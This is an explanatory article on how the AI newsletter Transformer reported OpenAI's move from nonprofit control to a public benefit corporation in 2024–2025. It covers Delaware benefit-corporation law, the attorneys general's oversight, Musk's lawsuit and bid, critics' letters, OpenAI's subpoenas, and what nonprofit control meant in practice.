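# Transformer's coverage of OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, 2024–2025

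## Transformer and the structure OpenAI wanted to change

Transformer is a weekly newsletter and news site on artificial intelligence, founded and edited by Shakeel Hashim, a journalist based in London. During 2024 and 2025 it followed the attempt by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to free its business from the control of a charity. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit arm in 2019. On 27 December 2024 it published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of that arm and give the nonprofit shares instead. It revised the plan in May 2025, and on 28 October 2025 it completed a recapitalization, which exchanged the old interests in the business for shares in a new company. The dispute throughout was over how much power the nonprofit would keep.

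### The newsletter

According to Transformer's staff page, Hashim had been a journalist and editor at the Economist, Protocol and Finimize, and had run communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. For about a year before the newsletter was public, he sent a private weekly summary to hundreds of people who worked on AI, some of them senior in government. When he opened it to everyone, Transformer described its intended readers as policymakers and people interested in AI policy, and its focus as AI safety. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, gives grants to reporters and has Hashim on its leadership team. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* confirms this and names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder.

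Hashim wrote most of Transformer himself in its first year. Issues came out on Fridays and opened with several "Top stories", followed by dozens of items of a sentence or two under headings such as Policy, Influence, Industry and Moves. Most items linked to the original report. In September 2025 Transformer announced that it was becoming a team of reporters and editors. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, Celia Ford became a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. By then Transformer had thousands of subscribers.

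Transformer also changed the format of its weekly issue, starting with *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*. The new format opened with a three-line list of news and one signed "Big Story", followed by short items. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* still used it in 2026. OpenAI's restructuring did not always get the lead. In the first redesigned issue, the Big Story covered a Senate bill, and OpenAI's talks with Microsoft got a line at the top and a few more under Industry.

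Much of Transformer's coverage of the restructuring relied on reporting from other newsrooms. On 27 September 2024, for instance, Hashim cited Reuters's report that the nonprofit would lose control of the business but keep a minority stake. For *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*, published in May 2025, the newsletter did its own interviews with Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. That piece also draws on Wired and a Politico podcast, using "told Transformer" for the newsletter's own reporting and "reportedly" for other outlets' work. Both pieces include Hashim's opinions, usually in separate sentences.

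### The structure of 2015 to 2024

In 2015, OpenAI was a tax-exempt Delaware corporation without stock. It had no owners or shareholders, as Luigi Zingales explained in *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't about the case. It therefore had nobody to pay profits to, and it relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, and technology companies contributed computing credits. Its articles of incorporation, as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, give its legal purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not the private gain of any person. OpenAI calls this purpose its mission. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically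 valuable work.

OpenAI soon seemed to need more money than donations could provide. In 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, and it created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could receive a share of the profits. The company raised just over $100 million in its first round, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

Taking investors' money put OpenAI's mission at some risk, and the 2019 structure included several protections. The most obvious was that the nonprofit controlled the company below it as a general partner controls a partnership, and could instruct it directly, as the host Rob Wiblin put it in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*. Even a large shareholder lacks that power, because shareholders elect the directors, who run the company.

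The company's operating agreement, the contract that set out how it was to work, also committed it to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's charter. Not For Private Gain quotes the clause that gives this commitment "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". If the business strayed from the mission, the nonprofit's board was supposed to step in. If the board failed to, Transformer explained, state attorneys general could take the matter to court.

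This was a strong duty, at least on paper. In January 2025 Transformer's *Scott Wiener gears up for round 2* quoted at length from an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the board's attempt to remove him in November 2023. Altman recalled a director telling staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. He disagreed with the board's conclusions and actions, but he did not call that reading of the mission absurd, and it was not absurd under the operating agreement. A director of an ordinary company could hardly have said the same. The episode also shows that legal power can be far from practical power, since Altman was soon back in his job with a new board in place.

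The profit cap limited what an investor could earn, and any return beyond the limit went to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times the sum invested, so somebody who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive $2 billion if that stake returned $3 billion, but nothing if it returned $400 million. A limit this high matters only if the company becomes one of the most profitable in history, which is the case the founders had in mind. If AGI came to do most of the economy's work, the cap would determine whether the proceeds went to a few early investors or to a charity with a duty to everybody.

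OpenAI disclosed all of this to its investors. Its investor agreements advised them to view their contributions "in the spirit of a donation", according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on economics and regulation. The company could put all its cash back into research and pay them nothing. ProMarket cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted more than $20 billion on these terms.

### What a public benefit corporation is

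OpenAI wanted to replace this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Two of its competitors, Anthropic and xAI, already had that form, as Transformer pointed out in October 2024. Section 362 of title 8 of the Delaware Code defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner. It must name the benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365 requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the certificate.

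The statute does not specify how much weight each interest in this balance should receive. It also gives directors wide discretion. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people stand to gain from the public benefit, as all of humanity would under OpenAI's mission.

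So the law permits a PBC to put its mission first in any given decision, but does not require it to. Suppose a model is ready for release, but the safety staff want six more months of tests, which would cost $2 billion in sales. Under the old operating agreement, the directors had to ask which choice served the mission, and the lost sales counted only to the extent that OpenAI needed the money to pursue it. A PBC's directors would weigh the lost sales in their own right. They could wait or release the model, and either way it would be hard to show that they had broken the law.

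Transformer wrote in May 2025 that a PBC must balance profit with the mission, whereas all of OpenAI's commercial activity had until then been legally required to serve the mission. This summary omits the third interest in the statute but gets the main difference right. Citing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the newsletter added that the founders had chosen their unusual structure over a PBC because of this difference.

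### The plan of December 2024

Transformer had reported parts of the plan over the previous three months. On 13 September 2024 it relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Altman intended to remove the profit cap as part of a new funding round. The Reuters story about control came two weeks later. On 4 October Transformer reported that the round had closed at $6.6 billion, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. It also noted other outlets' reports that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. Hashim thought the conversion "could prove tricky", because the for-profit entity would have to buy out the nonprofit's assets and because former employees and advocacy groups were already objecting. A week later the newsletter reported the likely legal form, a PBC, along with a Financial Times report that the surviving nonprofit would have access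 to OpenAI's research and technology and would pursue the mission.

The plan OpenAI published on 27 December was less generous to the nonprofit than that last report had suggested. The for-profit would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, and independent financial advisers would determine their value. It would use this wealth to hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said, probably correctly, that the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history. Not For Private Gain later described the nonprofit in this plan as entirely separate from the PBC, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

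OpenAI's reason for the change was that it needed more capital. It wrote that other companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Conventional equity means ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". This fairly describes the board's old duty, and the 2019 structure was designed to restrict the board in this way.

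The terms of the October round give some support to OpenAI's argument that it had to restructure to raise capital, since investors had apparently made their money conditional on a change of structure. But they had been willing to put in billions while the cap still stood, and the need for conventional equity is primarily an argument against the cap. OpenAI's post does not really explain why the nonprofit must also give up control. OpenAI itself conceded that the two changes could be separated when it proposed in May 2025 to drop the cap and keep a form of nonprofit control. *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), a legal commentary from Bloomberg Law, distinguished the nonprofit's loss of its powers under the plan from the operating company's release from its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes.

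Transformer had stopped publishing for the year on 6 December, so its account of the plan appeared on 3 January 2025, as one item in a holiday roundup. Transformer wrote that OpenAI was "ditching its non-profit structure" and was "impressively candid" that it was doing so to make investors happy. Hashim quoted two people who had left the company in 2024. Miles Brundage, a former executive, saw "red flags" that needed urgent attention. He argued that a rich nonprofit "on the side" was no substitute for a business whose own product decisions, such as those on pricing and safety measures, followed the original mission. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI before moving to its rival Anthropic, found it "pretty disappointing" that the goal of making AGI benefit everyone had given way to "much less ambitious" charity work in health care, education and science.

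The item matches OpenAI's own text well, with two reservations. First, OpenAI had written that its board was "evaluating" the structure, and Ghaffary (2024) reported it that way for Bloomberg in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, whereas Transformer's heading described OpenAI as "officially changing" it. OpenAI also wrote "our plan is", so this is a matter of degree, though the later reversal favours the more cautious wording. Second, and more seriously, Transformer did not mention that the PBC was to have OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. Without that fact, Leike's remark reads as though the mission was about to disappear. Under the plan, the mission would pass from a charity that had to put it first to a company that had to balance it against other things, and the charity would get a different job. Brundage's objection fits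 that arrangement better than Leike's does, because Brundage was asking what would bind the business.

OpenAI's plan for valuing the nonprofit's interest was also open to challenge. Financial advisers would set the value, and a low figure would leave the charity with fewer shares and the other holders with more. On 10 January, Transformer reported that Musk, already suing to stop the conversion, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of the nonprofit's stake so that bidders would set the price.

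## Who could block the plan, and who opposed it

Musk took his request for an auction to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, because they had authority over OpenAI that he lacked. They could go to court to stop the restructuring. Microsoft reportedly had a right to block it too, and a federal judge could do so if Musk won his lawsuit. The plan's other opponents, including former employees and a coalition of Californian charities, could only try to persuade others.

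### The attorneys general

When the directors of an ordinary company sell its assets for too little, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to act for themselves, so state law lets an attorney general act for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees and law professors, explains that Jennings had this authority because OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, and Bonta had it because OpenAI's charitable assets were in California.

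Bonta and Jennings enforce a stricter duty than the one an ordinary director owes. The signatories cite *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision, under which the people who control a charity with a limited purpose must advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A deal that clearly threatens either has no legal force, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. So Bonta and Jennings could object that the nonprofit was getting too little for what it gave up, which OpenAI could fix by paying more. They could also object that giving up control would harm the mission no matter how much OpenAI paid.

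Transformer treated the attorneys general of California and Delaware as a serious obstacle. In May 2025, it credited their pressure, along with a public backlash, for OpenAI's decision to keep a form of nonprofit control. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* pointed out that both could still block the plan after that decision.

On 12 September Transformer reported that the attorneys general had threatened the week before to block the restructuring, after deaths linked to ChatGPT. The report was one line in a long list of OpenAI news, and it did not explain how the deaths related to the restructuring. They are relevant to whether the business is serving a mission to benefit humanity and whether the people in charge will put safety before sales, though not to how many shares the charity should receive. If Transformer's summary is accurate, the attorneys general were considering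 the company's conduct as well as the charity's stake.

The same issue cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives were considering moving the company out of California because of the opposition there. Transformer added that OpenAI denied this and that Miles Brundage, the former executive, had "called bullshit". A move would not have affected Jennings's authority, which came from OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware. Neither attorney general sued, and both reached agreements with OpenAI in October.

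If Microsoft could block the plan, as reported, that power came from its contracts with OpenAI and carried no duty to the public. Microsoft could use it to bargain for itself, and had reason to, because the existing contract, according to Not for Private Gain, gave it no right to any AGI that OpenAI built. In September Transformer described the two companies as "inching towards" a deal that would reportedly keep this clause in a modified form. The negotiations are consistent with a veto but do not prove one, because OpenAI also needed Microsoft to exchange its old interest in the business for shares.

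### Musk's bid and lawsuit

Musk was one of OpenAI's founders and gave it more than $44 million, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). He sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular purpose and could not use the results for private gain. He also had a commercial motive, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

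In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Axios' *AI+* (2025) described the bid as unlikely to succeed. In Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Hashim thought Musk was trying to force OpenAI to value the nonprofit's assets "fairly", not to buy OpenAI.

The bid could do this without succeeding. If OpenAI's financial advisers had valued the nonprofit's interest at $60 billion, for example, the directors would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they were accepting that amount in shares when Musk had publicly offered $97.4 billion. The same issue of Transformer reported that SoftBank was planning to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $260 billion, so Musk's offer was more than a third of the company's value.

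However, the offer may not reflect a market price, because a competitor might pay extra to remove a rival, and a bidder who expects a refusal can name almost any figure. The directors of a charity can also refuse the highest bidder if the sale would harm the charity's purpose. But the bid did expose a gap in OpenAI's plan. OpenAI had put no price on the nonprofit's control of the business, which Musk was offering to buy along with the nonprofit's claim on the profits.

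Hashim also criticised Altman for rejecting the offer before the board had formally reviewed it, "which is not how boards work!" The criticism was fair on the reported facts, because the assets belonged to the nonprofit and its board had to decide whether to sell them. The board also rejected the bid, according to *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Transformer also reported OpenAI's best reply, which was that Musk could hardly argue that the nonprofit must never sell its assets while he was trying to buy them. Musk answered that he would drop the offer if OpenAI stopped the conversion.

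On 4 March Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction, which would have halted the restructuring until a trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win. According to Law360, she considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and found the founders' early emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient on their own. However, she offered to bring the trial forward, as O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

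OpenAI (2025) welcomed the ruling and said the lawsuit had always been about what was good for Musk, who had once wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Others thought Musk had done better than it seemed. The Obsolete Newsletter's *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* disputed reports that he had suffered a major defeat. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the law professor Joseph Grundfest took the judge to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. His reading seems right. A toss-up does not justify an injunction, but it is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which has to assure investors that its restructuring is lawful.

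OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk on 9 April. Transformer published nothing that week. It had announced in *Google breaks its promises* that it would take a break until late April.

OpenAI had completed its restructuring by the time Musk's case came to trial in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that shortly before the trial, OpenAI had asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted the start of the trial. On 18 May, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

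The jury answered only the questions about the time limit and did not reach Musk's allegations, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explained. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk donated without conditions, and whether they were right remains as unresolved as it was in March 2025.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that he would struggle because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Meanwhile OpenAI, valued at $852 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), could keep preparing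 to sell shares to the public.

### The letters to the attorneys general

On 25 April 2025, Hashim reported on the open letter *Not for Private Gain* in Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, organised the letter with two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. Three Nobel laureates signed the letter (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart), as did Luigi Zingales of the Capitalisn't podcast.

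The signatories' main argument is that no price could make up for the loss of control. A charity may use its assets only for the purpose for which it received them. A nonprofit that controls a leading AI company can affect whether AGI benefits humanity, and if it gave up that control for money, it could not, in practice, buy as much influence with the money. The signatories imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the proceeds on other good causes.

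They add that the nonprofit might get nothing for giving up control. If its new shares were worth only as much as its existing claim on profits, it would lose its authority over the business without becoming any richer.

The plan would also have weakened the attorneys general because, the signatories point out, only shareholders could sue a PBC over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders have a financial reason to want more profit. Other protections were in doubt too. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that most of the board was independent and that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The signatories asked why safeguards that Altman had praised in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

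OpenAI had repeated its argument about capital in Musk's case and added that its structure made it harder to attract skilled staff. A charity gains little from controlling a company that has fallen behind. The signatories replied that OpenAI's success serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor in the lead. They thought the best reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

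This is a strong reply, but it depends on the duty having some effect in practice. The signatories concede that OpenAI's management had tried to get rid of the safeguards even while they were in place. Nonprofit control would achieve little if the nonprofit's board simply did what management wanted, so the signatories also asked for a more independent board with its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had compromised the decision to restructure.

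Hashim wrote that the letter went further than earlier efforts because it called on the attorneys general to block the conversion, whereas earlier critics had wanted a higher price. That is a fair description of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had argued mainly about the price. But Musk was already asking a court to stop the conversion, and Meta, another competitor, had urged Bonta to stop it in December 2024. Meta had a commercial interest in the outcome, which the professors and former employees did not obviously share.

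In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), dated 9 April, the Californian coalition asked Bonta to sue. It wanted him to halt the plan until he had dealt with the alleged abuse of OpenAI's charitable assets, establish the assets' full value, and have OpenAI transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. Not for Private Gain would have left the assets with OpenAI's nonprofit and made it a better guardian. The coalition's remedy makes more sense to someone who thinks this nonprofit can no longer be reformed, but a new charity might end up with a lot of money and no say over how OpenAI develops AGI.

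OpenAI rejected both the coalition's petition and Not for Private Gain. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. In its statement on Not for Private Gain, OpenAI claimed that some signatories worked for Anthropic, which Transformer told its readers was false.

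### The subpoenas

OpenAI also suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. Hedley had said that some signatories of the April letter supported Musk's lawsuit, while others were "understandably cynical" about it because he owned a rival company, according to Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. OpenAI used the lawsuit to look for connections between Musk and its critics. A party to a case can send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to people and organisations outside it.

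Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* (5 September 2025) summarised a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI was serving subpoenas on its opponents. The recipients included the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The newsletter quoted Calvin as saying that people at OpenAI were "in this kind of paranoid bubble" and could not believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Calvin had signed the April letter and was a regular source for Transformer, which also quoted him in the same issue's lead story on SB 53, a Californian AI transparency bill.

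In October, after the governor had signed SB 53, Calvin gave a fuller account, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. A sheriff's deputy had come to the door with the subpoena as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode had supported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, these included messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin believed OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

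Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputed this. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that he said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information, and published an excerpt that he said contained every request for documents.

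Kwon's explanation would justify questions about Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a transparency bill to defend itself against Musk. A judge may also have thought OpenAI was asking for too much. The judge had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery", according to The Verge's article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but the subpoenas still did damage. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told The Verge that insurers had refused to cover the group, in at least one case because of the dispute.

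Transformer returned to the story on 17 October in *A deal not worth making*. It cited NBC News's finding that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to more critics than people had realised, including the San Francisco Foundation, and had failed to find links to Musk. It quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics", and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who conceded that the one to Encode "doesn't seem great". The article gave the accusation in detail but said only that Kwon "defended the moves", without explaining his defence.

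Transformer had an interest in the matter because its publisher received money from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The newsletter had disclosed this funding on 12 September, in a story about a Senate bill. OpenAI had reportedly subpoenaed the institute too, and the subpoena became public in October. Transformer's item of 17 October neither mentioned the institute nor repeated the disclosure, although the same issue disclosed a link to Open Philanthropy beside an unrelated article.

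The omission probably did not change the reporting, since the item was a short summary of another newsroom's work and Transformer describes itself as editorially independent of its publisher. But Kwon's defence was that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. In a story about that question, Transformer should have told readers that one of the groups involved helped fund the publication.

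## What "nonprofit control" meant in the May 2025 plan

On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the date on the April open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. This was the biggest concession OpenAI's critics won, and it came months before the subpoenas became news. OpenAI (2025) said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

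The May plan kept most of the December plan. The business would still become a PBC, and the profit caps would still be removed in favour of "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The nonprofit would get shares as well as control, but OpenAI said only that it would be a "large" shareholder. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that board chair Bret Taylor declined to tell journalists how large. He told them that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own directors at first.

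SoftBank, which could take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring failed, seemed content. Its finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. That could mean the nonprofit's remaining control was weak, or only that SoftBank had cared about the caps all along.

### Transformer's argument

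Lynette Bye wrote the lead item in that week's Transformer, *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*. OpenAI had not defined control, so Bye assumed that it meant a majority of the votes in the PBC. She also cited a Wired report that the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Her argument that this might not be enough has four premises:

1. Under the old structure, everything OpenAI did commercially had to serve the mission.
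2. If the business strayed, the nonprofit's board was supposed to step in, and if the board did not, the attorneys general could go to court.
3. A PBC's directors must balance the mission against profit.
4. The right to choose those directors does not change their duty.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer that it is "not really non-profit control in the meaningful sense" if the nonprofit merely appoints directors and the PBC runs things.

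Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law specialist at UCLA, wanted the nonprofit to have rights beyond its votes, such as a contractual veto over some decisions or authority over future AGI. She also wanted contracts to limit what investors could do, for example by stopping them from suing because the company had not maximised their profit.

Bye was right to present all this as depending on details that OpenAI had not yet published, but she included a narrow range of views. Apart from OpenAI's own announcement, the item contains no defence of the plan. Bye reported that the experts Transformer spoke to shared the doubts of Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee, who saw no victory at all. The only two experts she named are Calvin and Chan Loui. Yet Chan Loui had been more positive than Hedley, telling 80,000 Hours on 6 May that there was "something to celebrate" in the announcement and that she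 was optimistic about finding a way to give the nonprofit real control.

### Two letters to the attorneys general

On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta their answer to the Californian coalition's petition. In it, they rebuked the coalition for claiming that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control, which had been OpenAI's published plan when the coalition wrote.

Five of the people behind the April letter, including Hedley and Calvin, released a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2025), the same day. It assessed what the new plan would mean under Delaware's default rules, because OpenAI had disclosed so little. The two letters are on opposite sides, so the points they agree on are fairly reliable.

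OpenAI and Transformer agree that the mission used to come first. OpenAI told Bonta that Microsoft and other investors had invested "with profit always subordinated to the social mission". OpenAI's lawyers had no reason to exaggerate a restriction that their client wanted to loosen, so Transformer's premise is reliable. The exact powers that went with the restriction are less certain, because the operating agreement was not public. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who signed both of the critics' letters, said in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* that outsiders knew the agreement only from OpenAI's descriptions of it. They could hardly tell how much of it a new structure preserved.

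Not For Private Gain explained a point about enforcement that Transformer had left implicit. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, not the business, and their authority reached the business only because the nonprofit managed it directly through a wholly owned company. Any reduction in the nonprofit's power over the business would therefore reduce theirs too. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to Chan Loui, who agreed, that an attorney general would have to press the nonprofit to press the PBC, and that if the new structure was badly set up, the nonprofit might answer that it no longer had the power. OpenAI's lawyers declined to discuss the reach of Bonta's authority while the two sides were cooperating.

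OpenAI did not dispute the balancing duty either. Its lawyers promised that the PBC would come under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", and then listed the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. The capped-profit business had no such duty, so the nonprofit's control over the PBC could not be the same.

A more recent case shows how much freedom the balancing duty leaves directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, alleging that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal, and a Delaware judge dismissed the suit in July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*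 (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a PBC's directors need not put the best price first, as ordinary directors must when they sell control. The shareholders had also failed to allege that the committee ignored the other two interests directors must balance. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) concludes that the statute works like the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts defer to ordinary boards' decisions.

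The ruling undercuts one of the critics' bolder claims. In its introduction to the Whitmer interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that by default a PBC's directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". They almost certainly can if they inform themselves properly before deciding, though the ruling would also protect directors who put profits first. Transformer had said only that a PBC must balance the two, which was more accurate.

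### Whether the power to dismiss is enough

OpenAI's letter to Bonta answered one of Not For Private Gain's questions, which was whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. The critics had cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not decided. OpenAI now said that the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The nonprofit would also have to consent to significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company.

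That makes Calvin's conclusion harder to defend. Directors who can lose their seats at any time will usually find out what the nonprofit wants and do it without being asked, whatever interests the statute requires them to balance.

Not For Private Gain replied in a footnote that the nonprofit could dismiss directors who put profit first, but that their replacements would have the same duty and face the same facts, and "might be required to make the same choice". This is too pessimistic, because balancing three interests rarely produces only one permissible answer. A replacement who gave more weight to safety could lawfully decide differently. The power to dismiss would therefore usually let the nonprofit get the decision it wanted, if it watched closely and was willing to act.

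Whitmer said the nonprofit used to have its hand on the lever and would now choose whose hand was on it. Replacing directors takes time, and the nonprofit would first have to know there was something to object to. Removing a whole board over one product is also so drastic that the nonprofit might let many doubtful decisions pass first. The PBC's board, not the nonprofit, would hire and fire the chief executive unless OpenAI's documents provided otherwise.

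Having the same people on both boards would solve the information problem, but a nonprofit board that objected to a decision by the PBC's board would then be objecting to its own members' decision.

Nonprofit control also depended on the board's willingness to use its powers. In November 2023 the board had all its old powers, used them against Sam Altman, and lost within days. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described a repeat under the May plan as possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because Altman now had much tighter control of the board. If so, stronger legal powers would not have helped much.

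### A model with mixed safety evidence

The differences are easier to see in a single decision, again about the finished model whose delay would cost $2 billion in sales. In this version of the example, the test results conflict. Most safety tests went well, but one outside team got useful help from the model with a dangerous virus in 3 of 40 attempts, and a second team could not reproduce the result. The safety staff want six months to find out which team is right, but management wants to release the model now because a competitor is about to launch something similar.

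Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors could make this decision themselves. They would ask which choice was better for humanity, and the $2 billion would matter only if OpenAI needed it to pursue the mission. If OpenAI could raise the money elsewhere, they should wait, because the company could earn most of the lost sales later but nobody could take back instructions for making a virus. They could order the delay immediately, and no investor would have grounds to complain.

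The old duty did not guarantee caution, though. A director might sincerely believe that the competitor's model was more dangerous, or that wide access to this one would do enormous good. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI cites ChatGPT's 500 million users as evidence that it is delivering on its mission. A board that thought this way could release the model in good faith, but it could not do so for the $2 billion alone.

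If the nonprofit can only appoint and remove the PBC's directors, the PBC's board makes the decision and can value the $2 billion for its own sake. Given such mixed evidence, the board would probably release the model and monitor its use closely. The law would protect the directors if they had studied the test results and had no conflict of interest.

Before the release, the nonprofit could still dismiss the directors and appoint others, who could then choose to delay it. The new directors would need to study the evidence before voting, since the law protects only informed decisions. After the release, the nonprofit could sue. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company sue over the balancing duty, and the nonprofit would presumably own that much. But it would probably lose, and, as Whitmer pointed out, such cases can take years.

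If the nonprofit had a veto over releases, its directors could consider only what the mission requires. When the PBC's board voted to release a model, they could hold it back for the same reasons as under the old structure. The nonprofit would not have to dismiss anyone, and the PBC's directors would not have neglected their investors, because the final decision was not theirs. An attorney general who thought the nonprofit had wrongly approved a release could take that up with the nonprofit, which the attorney general supervises.

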